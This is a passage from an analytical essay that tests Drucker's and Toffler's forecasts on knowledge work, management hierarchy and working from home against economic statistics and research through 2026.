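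The constant-dollar share has almost no trend, which means that knowledge did not make up more of what Americans produced. Together, the two series imply that knowledge became about 30% more expensive relative to everything else between 1958 and 1972. Americans spent more of their income on knowledge over those years, but higher prices account for the whole rise in the current-dollar share.

That conclusion depends on separating the price of knowledge from its quantity, which is very hard. If a school pays its teachers more and they teach better, statisticians see only the higher pay. Machlup did not try to correct for prices, and Rubin and colleagues advised readers to take their constant-dollar figures with "several grains of salt".

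Drucker later described the same price effect in the 2001 essay that CFO carries, writing that the real cost of health care and education had tripled since the Second World War while manufactured goods had become steadily cheaper. But his 1969 forecast was about dollars earned and spent, so the current-dollar share is the right test. By 1980 that share was still almost 16 percentage points short of half.

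### Toffler's use of the figures

Toffler also relied on Machlup. Notebooks accuses him of citing the 1962 book, from *The Third Wave* onwards, as evidence that the economic foundations of civilisation were shifting. He still cited it in *Powershift*, four years after the follow-up appeared, and did not mention the follow-up there.

The criticism is fair for *Powershift* but not for *The Third Wave*, which came out six years before the follow-up. Shalizi also overstates a little when he says the new figures show "no essential change". The current-dollar share rose by a fifth in 22 years, which is a real change but a small one for a transformation Toffler compared to the invention of agriculture. Rubin and colleagues called it "an extremely modest rate of growth" compared with the predictions Machlup's book had inspired.

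Toffler could also have corrected one of his dates from Machlup's book. He dated the start of the Third Wave to the decade beginning about 1955, when, he said, white-collar and service workers first outnumbered blue-collar workers. According to the census figures in Machlup, the two groups were almost level in 1930, and white-collar and service workers were ahead by 1940, with 43% of the labour force against 40%. White-collar workers did not outnumber blue-collar workers on their own until the 1950s. Toffler's statement is true as worded only if farm workers count as blue-collar, which would be odd in a theory that assigns farming and industry to different civilisations.

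### Knowledge work inside other industries

Measuring the knowledge economy by industry misses most knowledge work. If a carmaker replaces twenty assembly workers with twenty engineers, more of its staff work with knowledge, but the knowledge industries have not grown because the company still sells only cars. If it then moves the engineers into a separate firm and buys their designs, the knowledge industries do grow, although everyone is doing the same job.

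Machlup dealt with some of this by counting research inside companies as a separate industry, but he could not do the same for management or bookkeeping. Marc Porat tried to in a nine-volume study for the US Department of Commerce in 1977. Godin reports Porat's estimate that the information economy made up 46% of GNP in 1967. Firms that sold information goods and services accounted for 25.1% of GNP. Porat got the rest by estimating the value of the information work that organisations did for themselves.

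Rubin and Taylor (1981), in *The U.S. information sector and GNP*, repeated the narrower measurement for 1972 and got 24.8% of GNP. They used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. On this measure, too, the information industries had stopped growing relative to the economy at a time when they had to grow quickly for Drucker's forecast to come true.

In *Information Technology and the United States Economy*, Jonscher divided the labour force into people who mainly handle information, from managers to typists, and people who mainly handle goods, and traced who used the output of each group. Households spent about 6% of their budgets on information services and equipment in 1960 and 9% in 1983. The 1983 spending accounted for 14% of what information workers produced that year, and the other 86% went into organising the production of everything else. For each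 dollar of production workers' pay, the economy used $1.21 of information services in 1960 and $1.60 in 1983.

Output shares and job shares differ because most information workers help to make things that are not information. Drucker used output shares for his forecast, but job shares suit his theory better because it is about how organisations of every kind should use specialists.

### Wolff's census series

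*The growth of information workers in the US economy, 1950-2000* (Wolff, 2006) provides the longest consistent count of information jobs. Wolff used six US censuses to classify 267 occupations in 64 industries. Information workers include those who produce knowledge, such as scientists and engineers, those who process data, such as clerks, and managers, who do some of both. Their share of employment grew from 37% in 1950 to 59% in 2000, while the share of workers who make or handle goods fell from about half to a quarter.

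Information workers made up 53% of the workforce by 1980. If Drucker had forecast that they would hold half of all jobs by the late 1970s, he would have been right.

But most of these workers were not the specialists Drucker had in mind. Knowledge producers rose only from 8% to 15% of employment, while data workers rose from 29% to 44%. Counting only knowledge producers, about one American worker in seven was a knowledge worker in 2000.

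The timing of the growth fits Drucker's forecast better. The share of knowledge producers rose by half a percentage point in the 1950s and by 2.3 points in the 1990s. The share of data workers rose by 5 points in the 1950s but hardly at all in the 1980s. When Drucker published *Landmarks of Tomorrow*, most of the growth was in clerical work, and the faster rise in knowledge producers had yet to come.

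Wolff also separated two ways the share of information jobs can rise. An industry can change its staffing, as when a steel company hires more engineers and fewer furnace hands. The mix of industries can also change, as when banks grow and steel shrinks, even if neither alters its staffing. Over the decades combined, changes within industries added about 4.5 points to the share of knowledge producers, and the changing mix added about 3. For data workers, the two contributed about equally.

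Changes within industries slightly reduced the share of knowledge producers in the 1950s, but added 1.5 percentage points in the 1980s and another 1.5 in the 1990s. This supports Drucker's view that organisations in general were coming to depend on specialists. Changes in the mix of industries are harder to interpret, because Baumol's cost disease can increase the share of the workforce needed in schools and hospitals even if nobody wants relatively more education or health care.

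The main American measures give very different answers:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on knowledge industries, share of adjusted GNP (Rubin and colleagues) | 28.6% (1958) | 34.3% (1980) |
| Firms selling information, share of GNP (Rubin and Taylor) | 25.1% (1967) | 24.8% (1972) |
| Information workers, share of labour income, from ratios in Jonscher | 56% (1960) | 62% (1983) |
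| Information workers, share of employment (Wolff) | 37% (1950) | 59% (2000) |
| Knowledge producers only, share of employment (Wolff) | 8% (1950) | 15% (2000) |

Drucker's forecast of one half is therefore too high by the first two measures, and by the third it was already out of date when he made it. Respectable statistics can support calling him either right or wrong. The first measure is still the fairest test, because he used Machlup's term and Machlup's kind of figures.

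### Occupations in 2026

Wolff expected the growth of knowledge workers to slow after 2000, because the technology boom had ended and companies were moving programming to India. Official statistics do not use his categories, but they can show roughly what happened next. These are the latest shares of American employment from the Bureau of Labor Statistics:

| Occupational group | 2025 | October 2026 |
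|---|---|---|
| Management, business and finance | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Professional | 24.6% | 25.5% |
| Sales | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Office support | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Service | 16.7% | 16.1% |
| Manual, including farming and transport | 21.0% | 20.7% |

Managers and professionals together held about 35% of jobs in 2003 and 43.6% in 2025. Some of this increase may be due to a new classification of occupations that the bureau adopted in January 2020. The bureau warns that later figures are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

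The apparent jump to 44.9% in October 2026 deserves even more caution because it compares a single month, when schools and colleges are in session, with an annual average. The 2025 average also leaves out October, when a government shutdown prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting data. The bureau's earlier annual figures show a share of 43.6% in 2023 and 43.8% in 2024, so it hardly changed for three years.

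Over a longer period, the growth of professional work looks steady. In the figures that Machlup used, professional and technical workers made up 4.3% of the labour force in 1900 and 10.6% in 1959, including the nurses, dentists and others whom he then excluded as not producing knowledge. In 2025 they made up 24.6% of employment. This is between the 18% that a straight line through the earlier figures would give for 2025 and the 29% that a constant percentage growth rate would give. Definitions changed several times, but the figures do not appear to show a sudden change in the growth of professional work.

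Clerical work grew from 3% of the labour force in 1900 to 14% in 1959, which accounts for more than half of the growth in knowledge jobs that Machlup found. Office support was still about 14% of employment in 2003 but is now about 10%. This decline fits the narrow definition of knowledge work that Drucker used in 1988 better than the broad one he used in 1967 and 1999.

Other rich countries have moved in the same direction, but their levels are hard to compare because a ranking would mostly reflect differences in how they classify jobs. In Britain, managers, professionals and associate professionals now hold slightly more than half of all jobs. Associate professionals include police officers, whom American statisticians count as service workers. In Japan, professionals and engineers make up about a fifth of the workforce, clerical workers another fifth, and managers only about 2%. Japanese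 companies certainly have more people in charge of others than that, but Japanese statisticians reserve the title of manager for fairly senior posts. They probably also classify as clerks many of the people whom Americans would call business specialists.

### Schooling or demand

In *The Age of Discontinuity*, Drucker argued that longer schooling led employers to create knowledge jobs, because young people who stayed in education for so long would no longer accept manual ones. Toffler put more weight on technology and the growing variety of products, which create a demand for people who can handle information. Both explanations predict more knowledge jobs, but they differ about pay. Educated people's pay should fall relative to other people's if their supply drives the change, and rise if demand does.

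Evidence from the 1940s favoured Drucker. Machlup estimated that knowledge workers rose from 23.6% of employment in 1940 to 27.3% in 1950, while their share of all employees' pay stayed at 29%. Their average pay advantage therefore shrank from 23% to about 6%. Machlup warned that results like these might be "statistical illusions", because he had to use the median pay of whole occupational groups. But the extra pay of American college graduates also fell in the 1970s, when an unusually large generation was leaving college.

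Since about 1980, the evidence has favoured rising demand for educated workers, rather than rising supply, as the explanation for the growth of knowledge work. The pay advantage of graduates rose steeply for two decades while their numbers kept growing. *Structural Transformation and the Rise of Information Technology* (Gallipoli and Makridis, 2018) ranks American occupations by how heavily they use information technology. Both the share of workers in the more IT-intensive jobs and the extra pay for those jobs grew with little or no pause. More schooling alone cannot explain both increases, since a larger supply of qualified people should have reduced the extra pay.

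## Company records on hierarchy and its causes

In 1988, Drucker forecast that by the beginning of 2008 a typical large business would have fewer than half as many levels of management and no more than a third as many managers. No statistical office counts levels of management, so researchers have used labour surveys, a consultancy's files on executive pay, and the careers that people describe online. None of these sources measures exactly what Drucker described, but together they suggest that large companies came nowhere near his figures.

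### Counting managers

The best-known count is by Gary Hamel and Michele Zanini, management writers who want companies to do without most of their managers. They found that the number of managers, supervisors and support staff in the United States grew by about 90% between 1983 and 2014, while all other jobs grew by less than 40%. Hamel and Zanini (2025) extend the comparison to 2023 in *Humanocracy, Updated and Expanded*. By then the number of managers and administrators had more than doubled since 1983, while other jobs had grown by 44%.

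They put the group at 29.1 million people in 2023, about a fifth of American employees. If they used the same definition throughout, there were almost six other employees for each manager or administrator in 1983 and only about four in 2023. Drucker's forecast required a large change in the opposite direction. Firms with more than 5,000 employees employed 29% of the workforce in 1987. If those firms alone had cut two-thirds of their managers, the national number of managers would have fallen by roughly a fifth, other things being equal.

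The category is too broad to test Drucker fairly, though. It combines 21.5 million managers and supervisors with 7.5 million people in human resources, finance, accounting and compliance. An accountant who supervises nobody is a specialist, and Drucker expected specialists to take over as managers disappeared. Hamel and Zanini are estimating the cost of bureaucracy, so they include such people.

Official figures for managers alone also rise, but less steeply. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey, management occupations made up about 10.5% of jobs in 2003, 11% in 2008 and 12% in 2019, the last year before the bureau changed its classification. The number of managers rose roughly 30%, from 14.5 million to about 19 million, while other jobs grew by about 12%. In an older series, which covers the years just after Drucker wrote, executives, administrators and managers rose from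 11% of jobs in 1983 to 15% in 2000, but that group also includes accountants.

The number of managers depends heavily on who counts as one. The household survey counts farmers and people who run their own businesses, but leaves out supervisors of shops, kitchens and building sites, whom the bureau classifies with the workers they supervise. The bureau's survey of employers covers only people on a payroll and found about 10.5 million managers in 2023. The polling company Gallup gives another figure, based on workers' own answers.

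| Count of American managers | Share of the workers covered |
|---|---|
| Hamel and Zanini, with administrators, 2023 | 20% |
| Hamel and Zanini, managers and supervisors only, 2023 | 14.5% |
| Household survey, 2019 | 12% |
| Gallup, early 2026 | 9% |
| Employer survey, 2023 | 7% |

Everyone in a company except the chief executive normally reports to one person, so the average span of control is roughly the number of employees divided by the number of managers. This gives about seven direct reports per manager on Hamel and Zanini's narrower count and about eleven on Gallup's. The second figure agrees with what managers told Gallup in 2024, when they reported an average of 10.9 people, according to EmEx, a newsletter about working life.

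Some of the growth is in titles rather than in management. American law lets employers avoid paying overtime to many salaried managers, so employers have a reason to give people managerial titles without managerial work. Ewens and Giroud cite research that found such title inflation, and give "Assistant Manager" as an example of a title that may carry little authority.

The share of American employees working at firms with more than 5,000 employees also rose, from 28.8% in 1987 to 36.4% in 2021. Hamel and Zanini report that firms with at least 10,000 employees now employ as many people as firms with fewer than 100. Larger firms have more layers. In *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies*, Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg followed manufacturers in France and found that when firms grew substantially, they added layers, and average wages fell in the layers they already had. This fits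 Garicano's model, in which an extra layer of problem-solvers lets the people below know less.

An economy can therefore gain managers without firms of any given size becoming more hierarchical. Drucker's forecast was about the typical large business, so the national totals are evidence against it, but settling the question requires evidence from inside large companies.

### The top of the organisation chart

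Hewitt Associates, a pay consultancy, ran a yearly survey of managers' jobs. To compare similar jobs across companies, it asked each company who reported to whom. *The Flattening Firm* (Rajan and Wulf, 2003) used the answers to follow more than 300 American companies from 1986 to 1998. These were the businesses Drucker had in mind. On average they were 85 years old and had 47,500 employees, and three-quarters of them appeared in the Fortune 500 at some point.

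These companies did become flatter at the top. In Wulf's later summary of the data, the average number of positions between the chief executive and the heads of divisions fell from 1.6 in 1986 to 1.2 in 1999, while the number of people reporting directly to the chief executive rose from 4.5 to almost 7. The 2003 paper puts the number of direct reports at 8.2 by 1998, so the size of that increase is less certain than its direction.

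Rajan and Wulf followed the same division heads' jobs over several years and found that they moved closer to the top, although the divisions hardly changed in size. Merging small divisions into big ones, whose heads would naturally be more senior, therefore doesn't seem to explain the change. Companies were also removing the people between division heads and the top, and the number of firms with a chief operating officer fell by about a fifth.

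This flattening was much smaller than Drucker expected. The fall from 1.6 to 1.2 was 25% in thirteen years. At the same rate, it would have reached 36% in twenty years, still well short of half. The figures also cover only the top of the company. If a division had five more levels below its head and kept them all, the loss of 0.4 of a position at the top would have made little difference to the total.

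A company can remove layers near the top while adding managers overall, because very few managers work at that level. Suppose a company has a chief executive, a chief operating officer and six division heads, with 200 managers under each division head. If the company abolishes the job of chief operating officer, it loses one of its 1,208 managers, all six division heads move one step closer to the top, and the chief executive's direct reports go from one to six. If each division then hires one more manager, the company has one fewer layer near the top but five more managers than it started with.

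Gulati, Marchetti and Puranam (2026), in *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, warn that people use "less hierarchical" to mean fewer managers for a company's size, fewer layers, or more decisions made at lower levels, and that these can change separately. Drucker expected all three to occur together.

Rajan and Wulf saw some signs of delegation. Division heads who moved closer to the chief executive received higher pay and larger long-term incentives, and more of them became officers of the company. But the chief executive also now dealt directly with people further down the hierarchy, so Rajan and Wulf were reluctant to call the change either centralisation or decentralisation.

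Wulf later came closer to calling it centralisation. In *The Flattened Firm: Not as Advertised* (2012), she added interviews with executives and data on how chief executives spent their time, and concluded that flattened firms can exercise more control from the top. An example from the 2003 paper fits this conclusion. In 2002 the chairman of GE Capital, General Electric's financial arm, left, and the heads of its four businesses began reporting directly to Jeffrey Immelt, General Electric's chief executive. Immelt gave his reason for removing the layer as "I want more contact with the financial services teams", whereas Drucker had expected companies to lose layers because specialists could direct themselves.

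### Competition as a cause

Rajan and Wulf offered three possible explanations for the flattening, but did not test them in detail: tougher competition, shareholders who made chief executives remove surplus managers, and information technology. Guadalupe and Wulf (2010) tested the first in *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*.

In 1989 the United States and Canada began to abolish tariffs on each other's goods. The agreement came as a surprise, since Canada's Liberals had promised to block it until an election was held, and the Conservatives, who supported it, won that election only narrowly. American tariffs on Canadian goods had ranged from zero to 36%, depending on the industry. If competition flattens companies, American companies in industries with high tariffs should have flattened more after 1989 than those in industries with low tariffs.

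Guadalupe and Wulf studied 230 manufacturers with 1,524 divisions. In an industry with the average tariff of 4%, the agreement reduced the distance between division heads and the chief executive by about 0.15 of a position, or 11%. It also increased the number of people reporting directly to the chief executive by about 0.32, or 6%. In a company with six division heads, each with one manager between them and the chief executive, the reduction in distance would be roughly equivalent to having one of the six report directly to the chief executive.

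The comparison is convincing because other explanations fit the evidence poorly. Guadalupe and Wulf found no effect when they reran the analysis as if the agreement had come a year earlier, so the protected companies were not already flattening faster. Canada's own tariff cuts gave American companies a larger market but did not flatten their hierarchies.

Competition explains only part of the trend, however. In this sample, the distance to division heads fell from about 1.5 positions to 1, and direct reports rose from 4.5 to 7. For a company with average protection, the trade agreement accounts for less than a third of that fall and about an eighth of the rise in direct reports. The arrival of a new chief executive was associated with larger changes in both measures than the agreement was.

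In the same test, industries that invested more in information technology as a whole did not flatten significantly more, and those that invested more in communication technology had more positions between the chief executive and the division heads. This does not fit Drucker's view that information technology would remove the need for managers to relay information. Even if computers made it possible to remove these managers and competition made it urgent, as Drucker could argue, the heavily computerised industries should still have flattened more.

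Guadalupe and Wulf's test of the effect of computers is much weaker than their test of the effect of competition. They had investment figures only for broad industries, so they could not distinguish a company that computerised early from a rival that did so late. They also had no sudden change in the availability of computers comparable to the change in tariffs. Finally, they studied senior management, whereas Drucker's theory is mainly about how specialists further down would work.

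### What computers did to decisions

A hierarchy reduces the number of communication links a company needs. A hundred people need 4,950 links to all keep in touch with one another, but only 99 if everyone else reports to one boss. Brynjolfsson and Hitt, in *Beyond Computation*, argue that many familiar business practices made sense when handling information was expensive but stopped doing so as it became cheaper. They do not think, however, that computers change a company on their own.

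A medical manufacturer, given the pseudonym MacroMed, bought flexible, computer-controlled machines to make a greater variety of products. It also abolished piece rates and let workers schedule the machines, but the workers carried on as before. One explained that the key to productivity was to avoid stopping a machine to change products, which had been true of the old equipment but defeated the purpose of the new. The plan succeeded only when managers started again at a new site with young employees who had not learned the old habits. The managers were so pleased with the result that they had the factory windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in.

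Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, looked for the same pattern across many companies. They found that computers and new ways of working were complements, meaning that each is worth more when a company also has the other, and that both went with a greater demand for skilled workers. In the paper's 1999 version, the new ways of working included broader jobs, more decentralised decisions and self-managing teams. Managers in their survey also thought that computers gave workers more autonomy.

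This is close to Drucker's description of specialists who work in teams and need little direction. But good management may explain both why a company buys good computers and why it trusts its staff. A finding about who makes decisions also doesn't show how many managers a company has.

Bloom and colleagues had a sharper test because they measured easier access to knowledge, which should move decisions down the hierarchy, separately from easier communication, which should move them up. They combined their own survey of manufacturers in the United States and Europe with data on the software each one used. The survey covered whether plant managers were free to invest, hire, launch products and run their own sales, and whether production workers chose their tasks and pace.

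| Technology | What it makes easier | What went with it |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise resource planning, which brings a company's records of orders, stock, staff and money into one system | Finding out what is happening in the business | Plant managers decided more |
| Computer-aided design and manufacturing | Solving problems on the factory floor | Workers decided more, and plant managers had wider spans of control |
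| Company intranet | Asking and instructing others | Workers and plant managers decided less, with no clear effect on spans |

A company that already tends to delegate may also be more likely to buy planning software, so these patterns do not establish a cause. To address this problem, Bloom and colleagues used distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading supplier of planning software, began. Companies closer to Walldorf were more likely to use such software. If distance affects delegation only through the software, comparing near and distant companies isolates the software's effect. But companies near Walldorf may also share other traits that affect delegation. For intranets, the researchers used differences in telecommunications prices that came from national regulation. Both methods strengthened the results.

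Drucker was therefore right about the software that gave people knowledge, which let them decide more for themselves, but wrong about the networks he expected to replace relays. Those networks tended to take decisions away from people.

Gulati and colleagues studied a more recent technology, software such as Jira that shows everyone on a team who is doing what, and by when. It comes closer to Drucker's idea of colleagues coordinating with one another. They reasoned that a technology can help each manager supervise more people or reduce how much supervision people need, and they chose this software because it should mainly do the second.

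They tracked 3,017 listed American companies from 2010 to 2019 and compared those that adopted such software with those that had not. After adoption, the share of managers among employees fell by about 3%, which is equivalent to a fall from 15% of staff to about 14.5%. The adopters also hired fewer managers for each non-manager, and their job advertisements put 5 to 7% more emphasis on skills for working with little direction. Companies may have bought the software because they had already decided to decentralise. Even if the software caused the whole change, the reduction was about a twentieth of what Drucker forecast.

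### Layers inferred from careers

The Hewitt data end in 1999 and describe only the top of each company. To see whole hierarchies, Ewens and Giroud used LinkedIn profiles collected between 2016 and 2023. They worked out the layers of 3,128 listed American companies from the careers of about seven million employees.

The first problem was the number of job titles, which averaged 1,033 per company. A program merged titles that shared common phrases, so the titles of software engineers working on user experience and on databases might both become "software engineer." This left an average of 259 roles per company.

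The next step was to rank the roles by how people moved between them. If many analysts become team leaders and few team leaders become analysts, then team leader is probably the higher role. The program starts with a rough order and repeatedly tries swapping two roles, keeping the swap if at least as many moves count as promotions as before. Many orders do equally well, so the program averages them and records how much each role's rank varies.

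That variation determines the layers. When people move between two roles in both directions, neither role clearly ranks above the other, so the program treats the moves as sideways and groups the roles into one layer. It adds another layer only where the moves between groups go clearly upwards.

By this method, the average company had between 9 and 10 layers. The median was 8, half of all companies had between 4 and 14, and one had 45. The results look sensible, since higher layers contain fewer people, who have more experience and more often have a postgraduate degree. Drivers and cashiers are usually at the bottom and vice-presidents at the top.

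Ewens and Giroud lowered their estimate of the average from ten layers to six in a revised version of the paper, which covers 3,454 companies and 18.1 million employees. The estimate depends on how a researcher cleans the titles and divides the ranks, so the exact number deserves little weight. The method is better for comparing companies than for counting the layers in any one of them.

These layers also differ slightly from Drucker's levels of management, because junior, senior and principal engineers may be in three different layers even if none of them manages anyone. General Electric's separate career ladder for specialists would have counted as extra hierarchy.

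Ewens and Giroud report that the average number of layers declined between 2016 and 2023. Only 18% of the companies in the sample changed their number of layers, and three-quarters of the changes were increases. Most of the decline therefore probably came from changes in which companies were on the stock market, so it is weak evidence that Drucker's forecast came true late. The method may miss some reorganisations, because it ranks each company's roles using data from all the years together.

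Other results help explain why companies keep their layers. After the Covid-19 pandemic began, pharmaceutical companies increased theirs by about 4% relative to other companies, as they tried to develop vaccines and meet a surge in demand. Companies also added layers as they prepared to go public, and again afterwards. Garicano's model would predict both increases for companies with more problems to solve. In the revised version, companies whose products face stronger competitive threats have flatter hierarchies, which agrees with what Guadalupe and Wulf found using a different method.

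The result about artificial intelligence has attracted the most interest. Ewens and Giroud measured each company's adoption of AI by the share of its job advertisements that asked for AI skills. After allowing for changes in company size and trends common to all companies, they found that a company's number of layers fell as this share rose, on all four versions of the measure. Each result was significant only at the 10% level, so a result this strong would turn up about one time in ten if AI had no effect. The four measures overlap heavily, so their agreement adds little evidence.

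The result is understandably weak because so few companies changed their layers during those years. It could also have causes other than AI. A company that hires AI specialists may be restructuring in other ways, and new kinds of jobs can change the pattern of promotions from which the program infers the layers. The measure covers companies that hired people to build AI, not those whose staff simply used it. The data also stop in 2023, before companies had AI agents that could carry out long tasks by themselves. The study is only weak evidence that AI reduces hierarchy. It cannot establish the cause, and it provides little evidence about the AI of 2026.

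Nor can the study score the forecast of 1988 directly, because it has no comparable figures for that year.

### Bureaucracy and adhocracy

Ewens and Giroud find a stable ladder of roles in thousands of companies. If adhocracy, with its temporary project teams, had replaced bureaucracy as Toffler expected, their method would hardly work, because there would be no such ladder for people to climb. They compare their result with an earlier study of a single service company, where the hierarchy barely changed between 1969 and 1988 and nearly all the important job titles remained important.

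Newer companies are a better test of Toffler's theory than old ones, since he could dismiss an old company's hierarchy as a leftover from the industrial age. Meta, which owns Facebook, began in 2004 and deals entirely in information. According to Hamel and Zanini, its front-line technical employees worked under ten layers of management in 2023. The defence contractor that Drucker used as an example of too much hierarchy had fourteen. Mark Zuckerberg complained to Meta's staff about "managers managing managers", but he had founded and built the company and controlled it throughout.

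Government hierarchies have not flattened as Toffler forecast either. Hamel and Zanini calculate that American federal agencies had one manager or administrator for every 2.2 other employees in 1998, and now have one for every 1.3.

A few organisations resemble what Toffler and Drucker described. Buurtzorg, a Dutch home care provider, employs 10,000 nurses and no middle managers. Its nurses have the same training and a clear task, like the staff of the hospital that Drucker used as a model. Valve, which makes video games, and Morning Star, which processes tomatoes, also operate with very little formal authority. These companies show that such an organisation can be large and last, but management writers have cited the same handful for years, which suggests that there are few others.

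Ewens and Giroud find that more hierarchical companies have higher overheads and lower revenue per employee than companies of similar size in the same industry, but also higher profits and steadier share prices. They produce more patents, of about the same quality, and their shares have performed about as well. These findings give little sign that hierarchy has become a serious handicap or that markets are driving hierarchical companies out of business. They don't prove that layers of management help, because successful companies may simply be able to afford more managers.

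Toffler has a better case if adhocracy means a way of working rather than a form of organisation. An engineer in a large company may join a new project every few months while keeping the same grade, department and pay scale. A LinkedIn profile shows the grade but usually not the projects. The self-managing teams that Bresnahan and colleagues studied and the team software that Gulati and colleagues studied suggest that project work has spread. But it has spread largely inside bureaucracies, which Toffler had expected it to replace.

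### Middle managers since 2022

In the 2020s, company leaders began to promise roughly what Drucker had forecast. Fortune (2025) reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was trying to remove layers of management by raising the number of employees per manager. The magazine also mentioned Alex Karp's plan to cut 500 of the 4,100 roles at Palantir, the software company he runs, although that figure is not a count of managers. In July 2026 the Indian car marketplace Cars24 abolished its job titles.

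The reasoning is often Drucker's as well. In March 2026 Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, and the investor Roelof Botha published the essay "From Hierarchy to Intelligence". According to *AI-Driven Organization* (Aksu, 2026), they regard the corporate hierarchy as a two-thousand-year-old way of handling information. Fortune (2026) made a similar case for larger teams, arguing that information travels faster when a senior executive does not have to relay it through two or three layers. It also cited a 2024 analysis by the research firm Gartner in which one business in five planned to use AI to reduce its layers, though such plans do not show that any managers have gone.

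Job advertisements for middle managers in late 2025 were about 42% below their April 2022 level, according to data from the research company Revelio Labs, reported by Quartz. But these advertisements peaked in April 2022, at the height of a hiring boom, and employers advertised far fewer jobs of most kinds after the boom ended. A company that stops recruiting managers may also still employ nearly all the managers it had before.

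The actual number of managers has fallen much less. *Big companies shrink manager, executive ranks*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites an analysis of more than 20 million white-collar workers by the data company Live Data Technologies. In the three years or so after the end of 2021, listed American companies cut middle managers by about 6% and senior executives by nearly 5%. Some of them stayed on in jobs without subordinates. At that rate, it would take about fifty years to remove two-thirds of middle managers. The period begins a year before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't have started the decline.

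Managers do not seem to have been laid off more often than other workers either. In Gallup's survey for the first quarter of 2026, managers made up 11% of laid-off workers who were still unemployed and 9% of the workforce, a difference too small to be statistically meaningful. Only 1% of the laid-off workers named AI as the main reason they lost their jobs. They might not know the reason, but companies that cut staff because of AI have usually been willing to say so.

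Employers may also be asking more of the middle managers they still want. Revelio Labs found in March 2026 that the share of middle-management job advertisements requiring leadership skills had risen by 3.2 percentage points in a year, more than for junior or senior jobs. Revelio suggests that companies need people to coordinate staff with automated systems. Advertisements don't show what managers actually do, but this interpretation is a reasonable objection to the idea that middle managers only pass on messages.

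The strongest sign of recent flattening is the growth in team size. EmEx reports that Gallup's average rose from 10.9 people per manager in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025. If every employee has one manager, that implies managers' share of the workforce fell by about a tenth in a single year. Official employment figures don't show a comparable fall. The broader group of management, business and finance jobs made up 19.0% of employment in 2025, about the same as in the years before. The average may also have risen because a few managers took on very large teams while most teams stayed the same size.

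## Surveys and experiments on working from home

In his chapter on the electronic cottage, Toffler wrote that if "as few as 10 to 20 percent" of the workforce moved home within 20 to 30 years, the economy, cities, families and politics would change almost beyond recognition. He did not forecast that this many would move, and had just said that nobody could yet know whether working at home would become the norm. In the next chapter he asked readers to assume that 15% would work at home, part-time or full-time, in 25 years, so that he could describe how they might live.

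Near the end of the book, Toffler went further and wrote that a "significant slice" of the workforce would do at least part of its work at home, and that this would probably be the most striking change in the new civilisation. He gave no date, except that he expected the whole Third Wave to finish in a few decades. As in *Future Shock*, the firmer dates came from other people. Harvey Poppel of the consultancy Booz Allen & Hamilton thought communications would be good enough by the 1990s to encourage "a widespread practice of working at home".

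### From 1965 to 2026

*The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023) estimates from time diaries that full days at home made up less than 0.5% of paid workdays in the United States in 1965 and only 7% in 2019. The share was about 3% in the mid-1990s, when Poppel had expected working from home to be widespread. It passed 60% in the spring of 2020, fell to 28% by mid-2023, and has since declined slightly. The latest figure, for July 2026, is about 26%, according to *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

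The figures since 2020 come from the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, a monthly online survey of Americans aged 20 to 64 who earned at least $10,000 in the previous year. The work-from-home rate moved between 24.5% and 27.3% in the five months to March 2026, according to *Work from Home Rate* (2026), a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database. Small monthly changes like these mean little, and the yearly averages are more informative. Among people with a four-year degree, the share of workdays spent at home fell from 34.8% in 2023 to 30.8% in the first part of 2026, so the decline may not be quite over.

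Working from home followed a similar path in Britain. Alan Felstead and Darja Reuschke, in *Homeworking in the UK* (2020), found that 1.5% of workers mainly worked at home in 1981, 4.7% in 2019 and 43% in April 2020. The Office for National Statistics found that 28% of working adults in Great Britain divided their time between home and a workplace in autumn 2024.

Estimates of how common home working is depend heavily on what counts as home working. Some official measures include anyone who does any work at home, even a teacher who marks essays after dinner. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) does this using diaries of a single day. The bureau's *Average weekly hours of work and percent of hours teleworked* (2026) measures hours instead. The Census Bureau asks how people usually get to work, so it leaves out most of those who work at home two days a week. Transportational's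 *Telework Rates Have Stabilized at Twice Pre-Pandemic Levels* reports the Census figures from a government audit.

| What counts | Latest American figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any work at home, on days worked | 35% of workers (2025) | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Full days at home | 26% of paid days (July 2026) | Barrero and colleagues |
| Any telework during the week | 22.4% of workers (2025) | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
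| Hours teleworked | 15.5% of hours (March 2026) | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Mainly working at home | 13.3% of workers (2024) | Transportational |
| Working only at home | 12% of full-time employees (year to August 2026) | Barrero and colleagues |
| Teleworking for all hours | 10.5% of workers (2025) | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

Definitions explain only some of the differences between surveys. In the online survey, 38% of full-time employees worked at least one full day of the week at home, while in the official household survey only 24% of full-time workers teleworked at all. The online survey may reach too many people who are comfortable with technology, and the household survey lets one person answer for everyone at the address. In *Measuring Work from Home*, Buckman, Barrero and colleagues (2025) found that the gaps between surveys shrink greatly when the questions and populations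 match, and they estimated that a quarter of paid workdays are worked from home.

The size of the jump in 2020 is also uncertain. The think tank AEI has criticised the group behind the online survey for charts that join its first estimate, from May 2020, to Census figures from before the pandemic. The criticism is reasonable, because joining two surveys that measure different levels creates a false jump. But surveys that ran throughout the period also show a rise. The Census measure went from 5.7% in 2019 to 13.3% in 2024. Axios' *Remote work continues to thrive* (2026) reports that in the time-use survey, the share of people doing any work at home rose from 24% in 2019 to 34% in 2022. So home working did increase, by a factor of somewhere between one and a half and four, depending on the measure.

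Barrero and colleagues describe the increase as equal to almost 40 years of growth at the earlier pace. This seems to assume the share would have kept growing by the same percentage each year. If it had instead risen each year by the average number of percentage points it gained annually between 1965 and 2019, reaching 26% would have taken about 150 years.

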